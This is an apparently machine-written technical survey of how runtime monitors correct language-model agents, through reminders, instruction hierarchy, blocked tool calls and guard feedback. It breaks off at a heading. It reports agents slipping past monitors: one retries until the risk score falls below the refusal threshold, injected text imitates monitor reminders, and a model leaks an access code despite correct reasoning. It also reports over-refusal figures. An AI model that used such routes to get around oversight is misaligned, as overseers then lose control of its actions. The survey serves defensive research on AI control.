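# Choosing the channel through which a runtime monitor corrects a language model

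## Where a monitor can act on a running model

A runtime monitor is a system that watches a running language model and decides when to step in. Papers also call it a guard, a critic or a verifier. It may be a second language model that reads what the first one writes, a small classifier, or a few hand-written rules. Monitors matter most for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a command line or a web browser, because an agent can delete a file or send an email before anyone has looked at what it is doing.

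A monitor that detects a problem still needs a way to correct it. It can add a message to the conversation, write into the model's reasoning, alter the model's internal computation or its choice of words, discard output and have the model try again, or rewrite the output. Each of these is a channel, the point at which the correction enters.

An example makes the channels easier to compare. A user whose disk is nearly full asks an agent to free space by clearing the build cache. The agent finds that an archive folder takes up far more room than the cache. Nobody told it to touch the archive, but it reasons that the files look old and is about to delete them when the monitor raises an alarm.

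### How a model produces its next token

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At any given moment, it can take into account only its context, a sequence of tokens that holds the conversation so far. The application that runs the model assembles the context from messages and gives each message a role. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's programming interfaces (APIs), lists system and developer messages for the application's own instructions, user messages for the end user's requests, assistant messages for the model's replies, and tool messages for the tools' output.

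A message's role affects its authority. OpenAI gives system and developer instructions precedence over the user's, and it presumes that the model generated the assistant messages. But an application normally resends the whole history with each request, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* points out that the assistant turns in that history need not have come from the model. Whoever assembles the context can therefore attribute to the model text it never wrote.

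The model converts each token of the context into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that compute new vectors from the old. These internal vectors are the activations. The model computes the logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, from the last of these activations. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) writes this as z_t = f(x_<t), where x_<t is all the tokens before step t and z_t is the logits at that step. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and a sampler draws one token according to them. That token joins the context, and the process repeats.

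Reasoning models spend many of these cycles on a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. OpenAI says this text can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. The model then writes either text for the user or a tool call, a structured request such as a shell command. The application, not the model, runs the tool call and adds the result to the context as a tool message. In the disk example, the monitor's last chance to save the archive comes after the model makes the tool call and before the application runs it.

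### Six points of entry

The table lists the channels roughly in the order they occur during generation, with what each would do about the archive folder and the minimum access it needs.

| Channel | Where it enters | In the disk example, the monitor... | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The context, between the model's turns | adds a message saying that the archive is outside the task. | Ordinary API use |
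| Reasoning | The chain of thought | writes "the user never mentioned the archive, so I should ask first" into the agent's reasoning, and the agent continues from there. | Permission to write in the model's own turn |
| Activations | Between the layers | adds a steering vector, a direction that goes with caution, while the agent works out its next step. | The model's weights, on a machine the monitor's owner controls |
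| Token probabilities | Between the logits and the sampler | lowers the scores of the tokens that spell out the delete command. | A bias setting for a fixed list of tokens; the logits themselves for anything more responsive |
| Sampling | After the sampler has drawn some tokens | discards the delete command, returns the agent to the point before it, and samples again. | Ordinary API use for whole replies; control of the sampler for shorter stretches |
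| Finished output | After the text or tool call is complete | rewrites the command so that it clears the cache and spares the archive. | Control of the application |

Some corrections belong in two rows. When a monitor blocks the delete command and tells the agent why, the application withholds the action, and the explanation reaches the model through the conversation as a tool message. A monitor can also take a tool away. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes an instruction that withdraws a named tool from a given point onward. If the agent had a separate tool for deleting folders, withdrawing it would protect the archive but also prevent the agent from using it to clear the cache.

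In principle, the channels overlap considerably. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that for any fixed context, some change to the logits will produce any chosen next-token distribution, provided the target uses only tokens to which the unaltered model gives some probability. So a reminder that leads the agent to ask permission has an exact equivalent in altered logits. But the monitor would have to know the distribution it wanted at every token, and a monitor that knew this would have little need for the agent. In practice, the channels differ in how much knowledge and access the monitor needs and in whether the correction leaves a trace. In Camargo's qualitative comparison, hidden instructions take up room in the context, while changes to activations and logits add no text to it. An agent can read a reminder and reason its way around it, whereas a logit change gives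 it no message to argue with, although it may still respond to the odd wording that results.

### When to step in, and with what

After an alarm, the monitor has to make three easily confused decisions about when to intervene, through which channel, and with what content. In the disk example, it could act when the agent's reasoning first mentions the archive, when the agent issues the delete command, or after the command has run and only a backup will help. Acting early allows a gentler correction but relies on weaker evidence, since an agent that mentions the archive may well leave it alone.

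Two corrections sent through the same channel at the same moment can have different results if their content differs, as with "Stop" and "the user asked only for the build cache to be deleted". Anthropic advises developers to word a mid-conversation system message as a statement of what has changed, because it trains its Claude models to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, which makes a command to ignore the user less effective. An experiment that compares a late, vague reminder with an early, well-aimed change to the activations gives little information about either channel, because the two corrections also differ in timing and content.

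Inserted text also ranges from on-policy, meaning the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, to off-policy, meaning it would not have. Anyone who can read the model's probabilities can estimate where an insertion falls in this range by averaging the log-probability the model gives to each inserted token. The difference matters most for a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's own turn and that the model must continue from. A curt sentence in the monitor's style is off-policy in the middle of the agent's rambling reasoning, even if its advice is sound. Sampling again avoids this problem because the model writes every word itself, but that also means the agent may repeat the same delete command.

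The last distinction is between always-on correction, which applies to every token or request, and on-demand correction, which waits for an alarm. Suppose a correction spoils one in twenty of the runs that would otherwise have gone well. Always-on correction ruins 5% of those runs. On-demand correction ruins about 0.5% if the monitor raises false alarms on one good run in ten, assuming that those runs are no more fragile than the rest. However, runs the monitor misses get no correction at all. A channel that is tolerable with an accurate monitor may therefore be too disruptive with one that raises many false alarms. Side effects measured for always-on methods also may not match those of on-demand correction. An and colleagues, for example, add their bias to the logits at every step of generation, whereas a monitor might step in for only a few tokens.

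### Four questions, and a poor measure of fluency

The channels can be compared by how reliably the correction changes behaviour, how easily the model can ignore or undo it, how it affects fluency and the model's other abilities, and how good the evidence is. If an agent reads a reminder, leaves the archive alone and then deletes it ten steps later, a test that stops before the deletion will show that the correction changed the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent could later ignore it.

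Researchers often use perplexity to measure fluency, but repetitive text can score well on it. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens it is exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)), so a text in which every token had a one-in-ten chance scores 10. Researchers treat lower scores as a sign of more natural prose. When a model gets stuck in a loop, such as "Delete the cache delete the cache delete the cache", its output becomes easier to predict with every repetition, so the score improves.

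In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared prompting, fine-tuning and three methods of steering activations on four open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They conclude that perplexity is an unreliable measure of fluency, since repetitive text can score well and fluent text in a complex style can score badly. As a reference, they used a larger language model's fluency ratings from 0 to 2, which they checked against their own blind ratings of about 1,200 samples. Agreement was decent, with a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, followed the reference ratings more closely than perplexity did. It is 3/9 for the looping sentence above. The ratio can also mislead, since a random string of different words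 would score a perfect 1.

Perplexity can miss repetition, which matters when choosing a channel. Macocco and colleagues found that when steering succeeded in introducing a topic, the text became markedly less fluent, at least partly because the models repeated themselves. Lower perplexity is hard to interpret even where repetition is less of a concern. An and colleagues, who penalised repeated phrases, adjusted the reading level of texts with Llama 3.1 8B and got a perplexity of 8.9, against 12.0 for prompting. The text may have been better, or just plainer and more predictable.

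Fluent prose also does not show that an agent is still keeping track of its task. Researchers often add a multiple-choice knowledge test to check general ability, but Macocco and colleagues object that such a test does not reveal changes in what a model writes. A better check for an agent is whether it did the task, which in the disk example means that the cache is gone and the archive is still there. The experiments in both studies differ quite a bit from the disk example. Macocco and colleagues had their models continue prompts such as "Tell a story" for up to 100 tokens, and An and colleagues used models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions.

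### What outside developers can use

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can use all six channels. Providers of leading models offer developers fewer channels through their APIs, and as of December 2026 they support the conversation best.

Anthropic accepts system messages partway through a conversation on its current Claude models, with the same priority over the user's words as instructions given at the start. The API refuses a system message between a tool call and its result, so in the disk example the application would first have to return a result saying that the delete call did not run, and then add the monitor's message. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, can ignore a system message right after a tool result, because Anthropic trains them to resist malicious instructions hidden in tool results and they can mistake the message for untrusted text.

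OpenAI lets an application change the system or developer instructions with each new response, and with GPT-6 models the application can also correct the model in the middle of a response. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes these mid-response corrections as additional user instructions, so they do not have a developer's authority. According to OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, they also do not undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started, which matters if the agent can run a delete command.

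The reasoning channel is nearly closed to an outside monitor, which generally cannot read the full chain of thought it might want to correct. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that a prefill returns an error on both models, although the company's documentation still shows one working on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI does not return the reasoning text of its hosted models, although the hidden tokens take up context and are billed. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that developers cannot switch off that model's reasoning and that the reasoning text comes back empty by default.

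Token probabilities are little better as a channel for correction. OpenAI's older interface lets developers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any chosen token, where −100 effectively bans the token and 100 effectively forces it. But OpenAI warns that reasoning models may not support every setting. In 2025 Microsoft listed this logit setting as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models on its cloud. OpenAI now tells developers to remove the temperature setting and requests for token probabilities whenever a GPT-6 model reasons, and Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out its sampling settings.

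With any model, a monitor can discard a whole reply and ask for another, since this takes only a second request. Editing the history is harder. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check meant to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train rival models. The check now ties each block of encrypted reasoning to the messages, tools and system prompt that came before it. If any of those change, the API returns an error, unless the developer opts to have the affected reasoning dropped. On Claude Fable 5.2, this applies to every account. A monitor should therefore be able to remove the agent's latest turn and sample again, because nothing before the remaining reasoning has changed. It cannot remove a bad step from the middle of the run, or insert a reminder at an earlier point, and keep the reasoning that followed.

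Providers don't face these restrictions on their own models, and some run monitors themselves. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment and triggers alerts. Since 30 October, it has also offered developers an automatic review in which a model approves or denies an agent's requests to use tools. An outside developer who wants to write into the reasoning or steer the activations needs a model with public weights. OpenAI has released such a model, gpt-oss, and a participant in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on the company's developer forum, notes that developers have full access to its reasoning text.

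## System messages and reminders in the conversation

A monitor usually adds its message between turns. When it raises an alarm about an agent, the application runs or refuses the pending tool call, appends the monitor's text to the history and sends everything back to the model. In the disk example, the text might read "The request covers only the build cache". The application can send this as a system message, as a user message, or as a line at the end of the latest tool result, below the list of folder sizes. Models learn to give the same text a different weight in each of these places.

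Anthropic says that later system messages take precedence over earlier ones on Claude models, so a monitor can tighten the instructions of the operator (whoever runs the application) partway through a run. A monitor can also send reminders that expire, using turn-scoped system messages, a feature now in beta. Such a message stays in the model's context only until the next user message or tool result arrives. The expired message remains in the history but uses no tokens, so a monitor can repeat a reminder after every tool call without filling the context with copies.

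### The instruction hierarchy and where it fails

The instruction hierarchy is a ranking of sources by authority, which developers train models to apply when instructions conflict. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, rank system messages first, then user messages, the conversation history and tool results. If I(C) is the set of all instructions in a context C, they define the active ones as

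A(C) = I(C) \ {i : some j in I(C) outranks i and conflicts with it}.

A higher-ranked instruction therefore overrides a lower-ranked one only if the two conflict. In the disk example, an instruction in a tool result to spare the archive still applies because the user gave no conflicting instruction. It would not apply if the user had told the agent to delete the archive.

Kariyappa and Suh gave three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma-4-31B-IT and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a system message that conflicted with a later user message. They placed zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two. When a model followed the wrong instruction, a language model judge read its reasoning to find where it first went wrong. Some models overlooked the system instruction, some recognized it but gave it the wrong priority, and some reached the right decision but then wrote a response that violated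 it.

Longer gaps between conflicting instructions generally led to more failures. In conflicts over things like word counts and formatting, Qwen mostly prioritized the wrong instruction when the two were close together, and increasingly overlooked the system message as the gap grew. Claude's failures on safety conflicts mostly came after correct reasoning. In one safety example, a model noted that it must not reveal an access code, then rewrote its instructions as pseudocode that included it. A reminder can bring back an overlooked instruction, but it helps less when the model's reasoning is already correct.

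Models are much better at recognizing that two instructions conflict than at following the higher-ranked one. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma to answer only in English and later asked it to rewrite its previous answer in French. It kept to English 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange and never after eight. But when they asked it directly whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it almost always answered correctly.

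They used this ability to make each model its own monitor. While the model starts its answer, a second copy checks the newest message for a conflict. If it finds one, the application discards the answer, adds a system message describing the conflict, and starts again. On the rule-following conflicts, a fixed warning to respect the hierarchy prevented many failures, and these specific warnings prevented more. The check raised Gemma's median response time by 17% on requests without a conflict.

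The warnings worked less well against an attacker that could revise its request up to eight times. They cut successful attacks by 56% on Gemma and 45% on GPT-5.3, but by less on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the fixed warning made more vulnerable. In almost all the attacks that still succeeded, the monitor had raised an alarm and the model complied despite the warning, so better detection would have prevented few of them. On harmless rule-following requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued unnecessary warnings 12.2% of the time, compared with 0.2% for Gemma.

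### Authority against recency

Instructions at the start of a conversation usually have the most authority, but dozens of tool results may separate them from the moment when an agent goes wrong. A late user message is recent but ranks lower. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated the effects of role and position by changing them while keeping the wording of instructions fixed. They gave 14 open-weight models small tasks with incompatible instructions, such as different ways of capitalising the same field name, and recorded which instruction each reply followed.

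When an operator's instruction in the opening system message conflicted with a later instruction, the Qwen 3 models followed the system message in only 6 to 17% of cases, and the Qwen 3.5 models in 12 to 42%. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models followed it in 63% and 76% of cases. OpenAI trained these models to rank system and developer messages above the user's, which may explain the difference, although the Qwen and gpt-oss models also use different chat formats.

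Models followed the operator's instruction more often when it was moved to the end of the conversation. In cases of conflict, gpt-oss followed a late developer message about 88% of the time, but followed the same text in a late user message, labelled as the operator's policy, only 54 to 63% of the time. On Qwen 3, moving the system message to the end raised the rate by 20 to 48 percentage points, but the system message still prevailed in a majority of conflicts in only 3 of 10 combinations of model and thinking setting.

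A late system message can thus have both authority and recency, if the model's format allows one. The format for Qwen 3.5 rejects any system message that is not at the start, so a monitor for that model has to choose between authority and recency. These results come from one-line instructions and tasks with at most six tool turns. The percentages exclude replies that followed none of the competing instructions.

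Laddha and colleagues found that when two conflicting instructions shared a message, models followed the first 72 to 95% of the time. A correction at the end of a long tool result may also be at a disadvantage, although this evidence comes from user and system messages. A monitor also cannot rely on the model to report that it ignored a correction, since at most 2.9% of replies to conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged about it.

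Other comparisons confirm that the value of the system role depends on the model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that the system role helped an instruction in some of its eight models, hurt it in others and made no difference in the rest. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (Yeo and Kim, 2026) tested 16 models on questions about images. When the user told the model to disregard the system constraints, GPT-5.4 still complied with 83.3% of them, but Qwen3-VL-32B's compliance fell from 60.9% to 8.4%.

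Yeo and Kim also found that system constraints can reduce accuracy even without a conflict. Every model lost between 30 and 70% of its accuracy on the underlying question, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 83.1 to 52.4. Many of their constraints were demanding, such as adopting a persona or listing the coordinates of objects before answering. A short reminder of what the user asked for probably reduces accuracy less, but they did not test one.

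### Why OpenDev sends reminders as the user

OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, puts its reminders in the user role. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), by OpenDev's developer, reports that agents consistently began to neglect their system prompt in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. For example, an agent told to run the tests after every edit would do so at first and then stop.

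OpenDev uses eight detectors to look for signs of trouble, such as five file reads in a row or an agent that declares itself finished with items left on its to-do list. When one finds a sign, OpenDev adds a short reminder just before the next model call. Early versions sent some reminders at every step, and agents got stuck responding to them. OpenDev now sends an agent at most two reminders about unfinished items and at most three about recovering from an error.

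Bui argues that after 40 turns another system message no longer stands out, whereas a user message looks like something that has just happened and needs a response. In early experiments, Bui writes, user-role reminders brought "noticeably higher compliance rates". Bui gives no figures and does not describe the experiments, so this is a developer's experience rather than a measurement. OpenDev does not always use the user role, since Bui also describes sending advice on failed tool calls as system messages. Laddha and colleagues' gpt-oss results point the other way, but they did not test conversations close to 40 turns long.

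The evidence that reminders help is stronger than the evidence that they belong in the user role. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a separate memory agent that steps in when an agent stops using information it should be acting on. The memory agent raised task success for several models on two agent benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and τ²-Bench.

### How long a correction lasts

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how long agents keep following a correction. Its system diagnoses a failed run, puts written advice at the start of the next attempt, and can also supervise that attempt. The evaluation used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail, airline and banking.

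The adherence test covered 173 reruns with supervision turned off. A rerun counted as adherent until it first violated one of the concrete instructions extracted from the advice, such as a tool to avoid or a required action. Immediately after the advice, 99% of reruns were adherent. The share fell to 71% by the fifth tool call and below half by the thirteenth. On Banking, which had the longest tasks, it fell below half by the eighth.

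Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the advice moving out of the agent's effective attention. The curve does not establish this, because a rerun that slips once never counts as adherent again, so the share of adherent reruns can only fall. Even if the advice never lost influence, a constant 5% risk of slipping at each step would leave about half the reruns adherent after 13 steps. Reruns slipped faster over the first five steps than over the next eight, which may have been because some tasks led the agent to break the advice early on. Whatever the cause, giving advice at the start was not enough to keep the agent following it in most long reruns.

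With supervision on, AgentTether can deliver a correction in two ways. It can append text to a tool result before the agent sees it, or it can insert a synthetic user message after the agent replies and give the agent another turn. Zhao and colleagues consider the synthetic message more forceful and reserve it for replies that stray from the task or would end it too early.

AgentTether has several rules to limit over-correction. It intervenes only when there is a specific sign of trouble, such as a repeated call or an unexpected destructive action, and each intervention must relate to the existing advice. It also spaces interventions out and removes duplicates. It reminds the agent of forgotten advice only after five tool calls, and at most three times per run. Once the agent has taken all the expected corrective actions, AgentTether stops intervening.

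Supervision helped most on Banking, where Qwen3.7-max had failed 83 tasks on the first attempt. Within three reruns, advice alone repaired 39 of them (47%), and advice with supervision repaired 49 (59%). Supervision rescued 13 of the 44 tasks that advice alone had not repaired, a recovery rate (the share of failing runs that a correction rescues) of 30%. It lost 3 of the 39 that advice alone had repaired, a disruption rate (the share of succeeding runs that a correction ruins) of 8%. Chance differences between reruns contribute to both rates.

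The benefit was smaller elsewhere. Supervision added 4.7 points on Banking with GPT-5.4. With Qwen3.7-max, it repaired one more task in Retail and made no net difference in Airline. Zhao and colleagues included only tasks that had failed at first, so the results do not show how often supervision would cause a run to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded.

The 13 rescued Banking tasks averaged 11.3 interventions each, and the 3 lost tasks averaged 29.3. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated warnings around a necessary action can make an agent rethink its plan instead of taking the action. Only three tasks were lost, so it is also possible that runs already going badly set off more warnings.

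### A monitor trained to intervene sparingly

TrajSafe makes similar decisions in ordinary chat, where a malicious user can split a harmful project into a series of less alarming requests. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) trained it from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*. Before each assistant reply, it reads the conversation, including the user's new message. It does nothing by default, but when it intervenes, it adds system-side guidance for the assistant, which may be to ask about the user's purpose, limit what it provides, steer towards a safer goal or refuse.

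Guo and colleagues first trained TrajSafe on example interventions and then used reinforcement learning with the reward

R = ½(1 − h) + ½s.

Here h is a harmfulness score for the conversation, from 0 to 1, and s rewards restraint. In harmless conversations, s reaches 1 only if TrajSafe never intervenes. In malicious ones, s is 0 if TrajSafe never intervenes and 1 if it intervenes once or twice. Each further intervention lowers s by 0.3.

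The TrajSafe evaluation used 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios with simulated users. The table shows how often the assistant gave harmful help in the malicious scenarios and how often it refused unnecessarily in the harmless ones.

| Assistant | Harmful help, alone | Harmful help, with TrajSafe | Over-refusal, alone | Over-refusal, with TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 9.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |
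| Qwen3-4B | 42.4% | 0.8% | 21.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.4% | 0.8% | 12.3% | 15.1% |

The training made a large difference. With Llama, a monitor that used the same channel but relied on prompting alone intervened on 94% of turns in harmless conversations. It left harmful help at 54.6% and raised over-refusal to 34.3%. TrajSafe intervened on only about 5% of harmless turns, and general ability hardly suffered. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, went from 68.7 to 68.3, and its average on a test of multi-turn instruction following stayed at 20.5.

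These results show that well-timed guidance can work very well in chat. They are weaker evidence that it would work for agents, because the conversations involved no tools and the simulated users did not adapt their tactics to TrajSafe.

### When a correction looks like an attack

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page returned by a tool. Developers therefore train models to distrust instructions in tool results, and a model trained this way may also distrust a genuine correction placed there. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 can ignore a system message right after a tool result, which is direct evidence of the problem. For these models, Anthropic advises developers to relay a user's new request as user text. It still recommends separate system messages for reminders, so the models may also distrust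 a monitor's reminders.

Other models do act on corrections in or near tool results. In the 13 Banking tasks that AgentTether's supervision rescued, every recorded intervention was text appended to a tool result. Kariyappa and Suh's monitor also added system warnings when it found a conflict in tool output. On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection against agents, these warnings cut the success rate of attacks on Gemma from 3.69% to zero without reducing its success on the user's tasks.

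AgentTether's supervision helped GPT-5.4 less, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to fewer lapses that needed correcting. Greater distrust of tool results could also explain the difference. Trying the same corrections in another role would help to settle the matter, but they did not do this. Tests with prewritten tool results can also miss how a working agent behaves. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) point out in *IH-Benchmark* that IHEval, an earlier test of the hierarchy, supplied both the tool calls and their results instead of letting the model choose and run tools.

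In Laddha and colleagues' tests, the two gpt-oss models followed a line in a tool result over the user's instruction in 23% and 31% of conflicts. A monitor could use that influence, but so could an attacker who copies the style of its reminders. Laddha and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks succeeded more often when injected text imitated the formatting of separate messages. In another experiment they cite, a note from a "verified source" led seven of eight models to abandon 45 to 88% of their correct trivia answers. A heading such as "Notice from the monitor" therefore offers little protection against imitation.

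The system role is harder to forge because the application assigns it, so a web page cannot create a real system message. But the monitor can undermine this protection by quoting the page in its warning. Anthropic warns that outside text placed in a system message gains the operator's authority, so the monitor should describe a suspicious instruction in its own words. If the agent is about to do something irreversible, such as deleting the archive, the application can also refuse the tool call, which protects the archive without relying on the agent following the message.

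## Blocking an agent's action and telling it why

Refusing the delete command protects the archive, but the user still wants to free up space. So the application can also tell the agent what was wrong and let it try again, in the hope that the agent can complete the task.

### From a proposed call to a retry limit

When the agent writes a tool call, the application holds it while the monitor checks it. If the monitor approves the call, the application runs it and returns the result. If the monitor rejects the call, the application drops it and returns an explanation in place of the result. The agent then proposes something else, and the monitor checks the new call from scratch. The monitor can reject several calls in a row, so the application limits retries. When the agent reaches the limit, the application can end the task or hand it to a person.

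Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, write the check as two functions:

r = W(x, a, P)

b = G(r)

Here x is the context, a is the proposed call and P is the set of safety rules. W is a language model that predicts the call's consequences, and r is its assessment, which contains a risk judgment and an explanation. The gate G uses r to set b, which determines whether the call may run. After a refusal, the application adds the rejected call and the explanation to x and asks the agent for a new call.

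The monitor can block an action without the agent's cooperation. The quality of the next proposed action depends on whether the agent understands the explanation, accepts it and has a permitted way to continue.

Retries also give the agent more chances to get past the monitor. Zhao, Liu and colleagues describe a simulated household task in which an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The monitor refused and advised switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the monitor rated the risk at 0.45, below the 0.7 needed for a refusal, although the strip was still on. The agent poured the water, and the run failed both its safety check and its task. A monitor that checked whether the reason for its earlier refusal still applied might have refused again.

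### Stopping the run or returning feedback

The simplest alternative to this loop is to end the run at the first alarm. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using the same guard model, TS-Guard, which reads the agent's history and rates each proposed call. The guard was tested inside LlamaFirewall, an existing system that ends the run when it detects an attack, and inside the paper's own TS-Flow, which passes the guard's output to the agent and lets it continue.

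The two tests of prompt injection were AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB). ASB's direct attacks arrive in the user's prompt, and its indirect attacks arrive in material from tools. Each table cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of user tasks completed.

| Agent and test | No guard | Stop the run | Return feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.2 / 26.9 | 1.0 / 20.8 | 1.2 / 42.8 |
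| GPT-4o, ASB direct | 82.3 / 12.5 | 5.5 / 2.8 | 6.8 / 18.9 |
| GPT-4o, ASB indirect | 80.0 / 48.0 | 5.5 / 46.6 | 6.2 / 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.6 / 42.6 | 1.1 / 36.5 | 1.8 / 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB direct | 95.3 / 18.8 | 5.8 / 4.0 | 7.3 / 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB indirect | 86.5 / 52.3 | 6.5 / 50.0 | 7.0 / 58.1 |

Returning feedback let through more attacks in every row, by at most 1.5 points, but it also raised task completion by 2 to 26 points. Agents given feedback even completed more tasks than unguarded agents did, presumably because the planted instructions had been drawing the unguarded agents away from the user's request.

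The comparison is imperfect because LlamaFirewall also filters inputs with a second detector, which may have stopped some runs that TS-Guard would have allowed. Feedback is also less useful when the whole request is harmful. On AgentHarm, a test made up of such requests, GPT-4o refused 96.6% when the system stopped runs and 94.3% when the system returned feedback.

The advantage of feedback disappeared with a less accurate monitor. When Mou and colleagues replaced TS-Guard with another guard model, ShieldAgent, GPT-4o completed only 24.9% of its AgentDojo tasks, fewer than with no guard. In recorded AgentDojo runs, ShieldAgent had caught 97% of the unsafe calls but judged only 61% of all calls correctly, compared with 92% for TS-Guard. Most of ShieldAgent's errors were therefore false alarms, and explaining a false alarm steers the agent away from a correct call.

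Mou and colleagues also tested how much of the guard's feedback the agent needs. TS-Guard's full output analyses the history and assesses whether the user's request is harmful and whether the proposed call is linked to an attack. On the indirect ASB attacks, giving Qwen2.5-14B only the safety rating instead of the full output raised attack success from 7.0% to 26.0% and cut task completion from 58.1% to 52.5%, about the same completion rate as with no guard.

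The loss in task completion is easy to understand, since an agent given only a rating does not know which instruction to ignore. The rise in successful attacks is more surprising, because a gate that withheld every flagged call should have kept stopping them. Agents without an explanation may have gone on to try other harmful calls that the guard did not flag. Some flagged calls may also have gone through. Mou and colleagues describe TS-Flow as adding feedback to the agent's context and concede that agents sometimes fail to take it in. Some of TS-Flow's protection may therefore have depended on the agent's cooperation.

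### Removing the explanation and keeping the gate

Zhao, Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the explanation from that of the block more directly, by changing what the agent was told after a refusal. They used HarnessAudit, which scores safety and task completion from 0 to 100 on digital office tasks with rules about tools, files and information flow.

In one condition, the agent received no explanation or advice. In others, it received an unrelated remark (such as that the workspace contains several folders), filler as long as the real explanation, or the real explanation with its key words garbled. The monitor's risk judgment stayed the same in all these conditions, so the gate could still refuse calls. Another condition, full inversion, reversed the judgment as well, so the gate refused calls the monitor considered safe and allowed those it considered risky. Finally, Zhao, Liu and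 colleagues replaced the prediction with evidence from running the call in a separate copy of the environment.

The table shows the results they give in figures for Qwen3.5-27B.

| Feedback | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal explanation | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated remark | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Full inversion | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Evidence from a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

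Replacing the explanation with an unrelated remark made the agent no less safe but lowered its task completion by 10.5 points. GLM-5.3-Flash behaved similarly, with higher safety and lower task completion when its feedback was empty, unrelated or garbled. For these two models, the safety seems to have come from the block, and the explanation seems to have helped them finish the task. But empty, unrelated and garbled feedback lowered both scores for Gemini-3.7-Flash, so that model evidently used the explanations to act more safely as well as to finish the task.

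The conditions with empty, unrelated or filler text removed the monitor's numerical risk score along with its explanation, leaving only its yes-or-no judgment. Where the gate normally compares the score with a threshold, removing the score could have made the gate stricter, which would also raise safety and lower completion. Garbled feedback kept the score, and GLM's results still moved in the same direction, which suggests that a stricter gate was not the whole explanation.

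A safety score means little by itself. Under full inversion, Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety but 4.7 for task completion, most likely because the gate refused so many ordinary calls that the agent rarely got far enough to break a rule.

Better evidence did not reliably help either. Trial runs raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 with normal feedback to 82.4, but slightly lowered Qwen's and GLM's. A trial run shows what one call does, but the agent can still break a rule later.

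### When a guardrail makes an agent less safe

A monitor can also advise an agent without blocking its actions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking the monitor about a planned action and left the decision to the agent. On HarnessAudit, this lowered Qwen's safety score from 76.8 to 73.4 and GLM's from 64.4 to 62.5, while Gemini's and GPT-5.6-Terra's scores rose slightly. Qwen's score also fell, by 5.9 and 4.8 points, when each of two other models made the monitor's predictions, so its decline is probably not due to chance.

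The recorded reasoning suggests why advice can backfire. In one run, an agent preparing an irreversible compliance filing first asked the monitor for a prediction. The monitor predicted no violation, so the agent treated this fallible prediction as clearance and filed the report. Filing it broke a rule about access to records. Agents on HarnessAudit usually changed their next action after asking for advice, but for every model, at most 20% of the recorded cases went from an unsafe action to a safe one.

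Adding the gate raised the HarnessAudit safety scores of all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points. It helped less consistently on IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. The share of runs confirmed to have finished the task safely rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini, but fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM and slightly for Qwen and Terra.

Those small dips may be noise. When Terra had the optional advice tool on IS-Bench, its rate of safe success fell from 27.5% to 22.0%, even though it never asked for advice. Either the tool's presence changed its behaviour or repeated runs can differ by that much. GLM's loss of 7.1 points is only a little larger, so it may indicate harm but is not firm evidence of it. The gate clearly increased token use, multiplying the average number of tokens per task by 6.3 on HarnessAudit and 3.2 on IS-Bench.

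### How often agents recover

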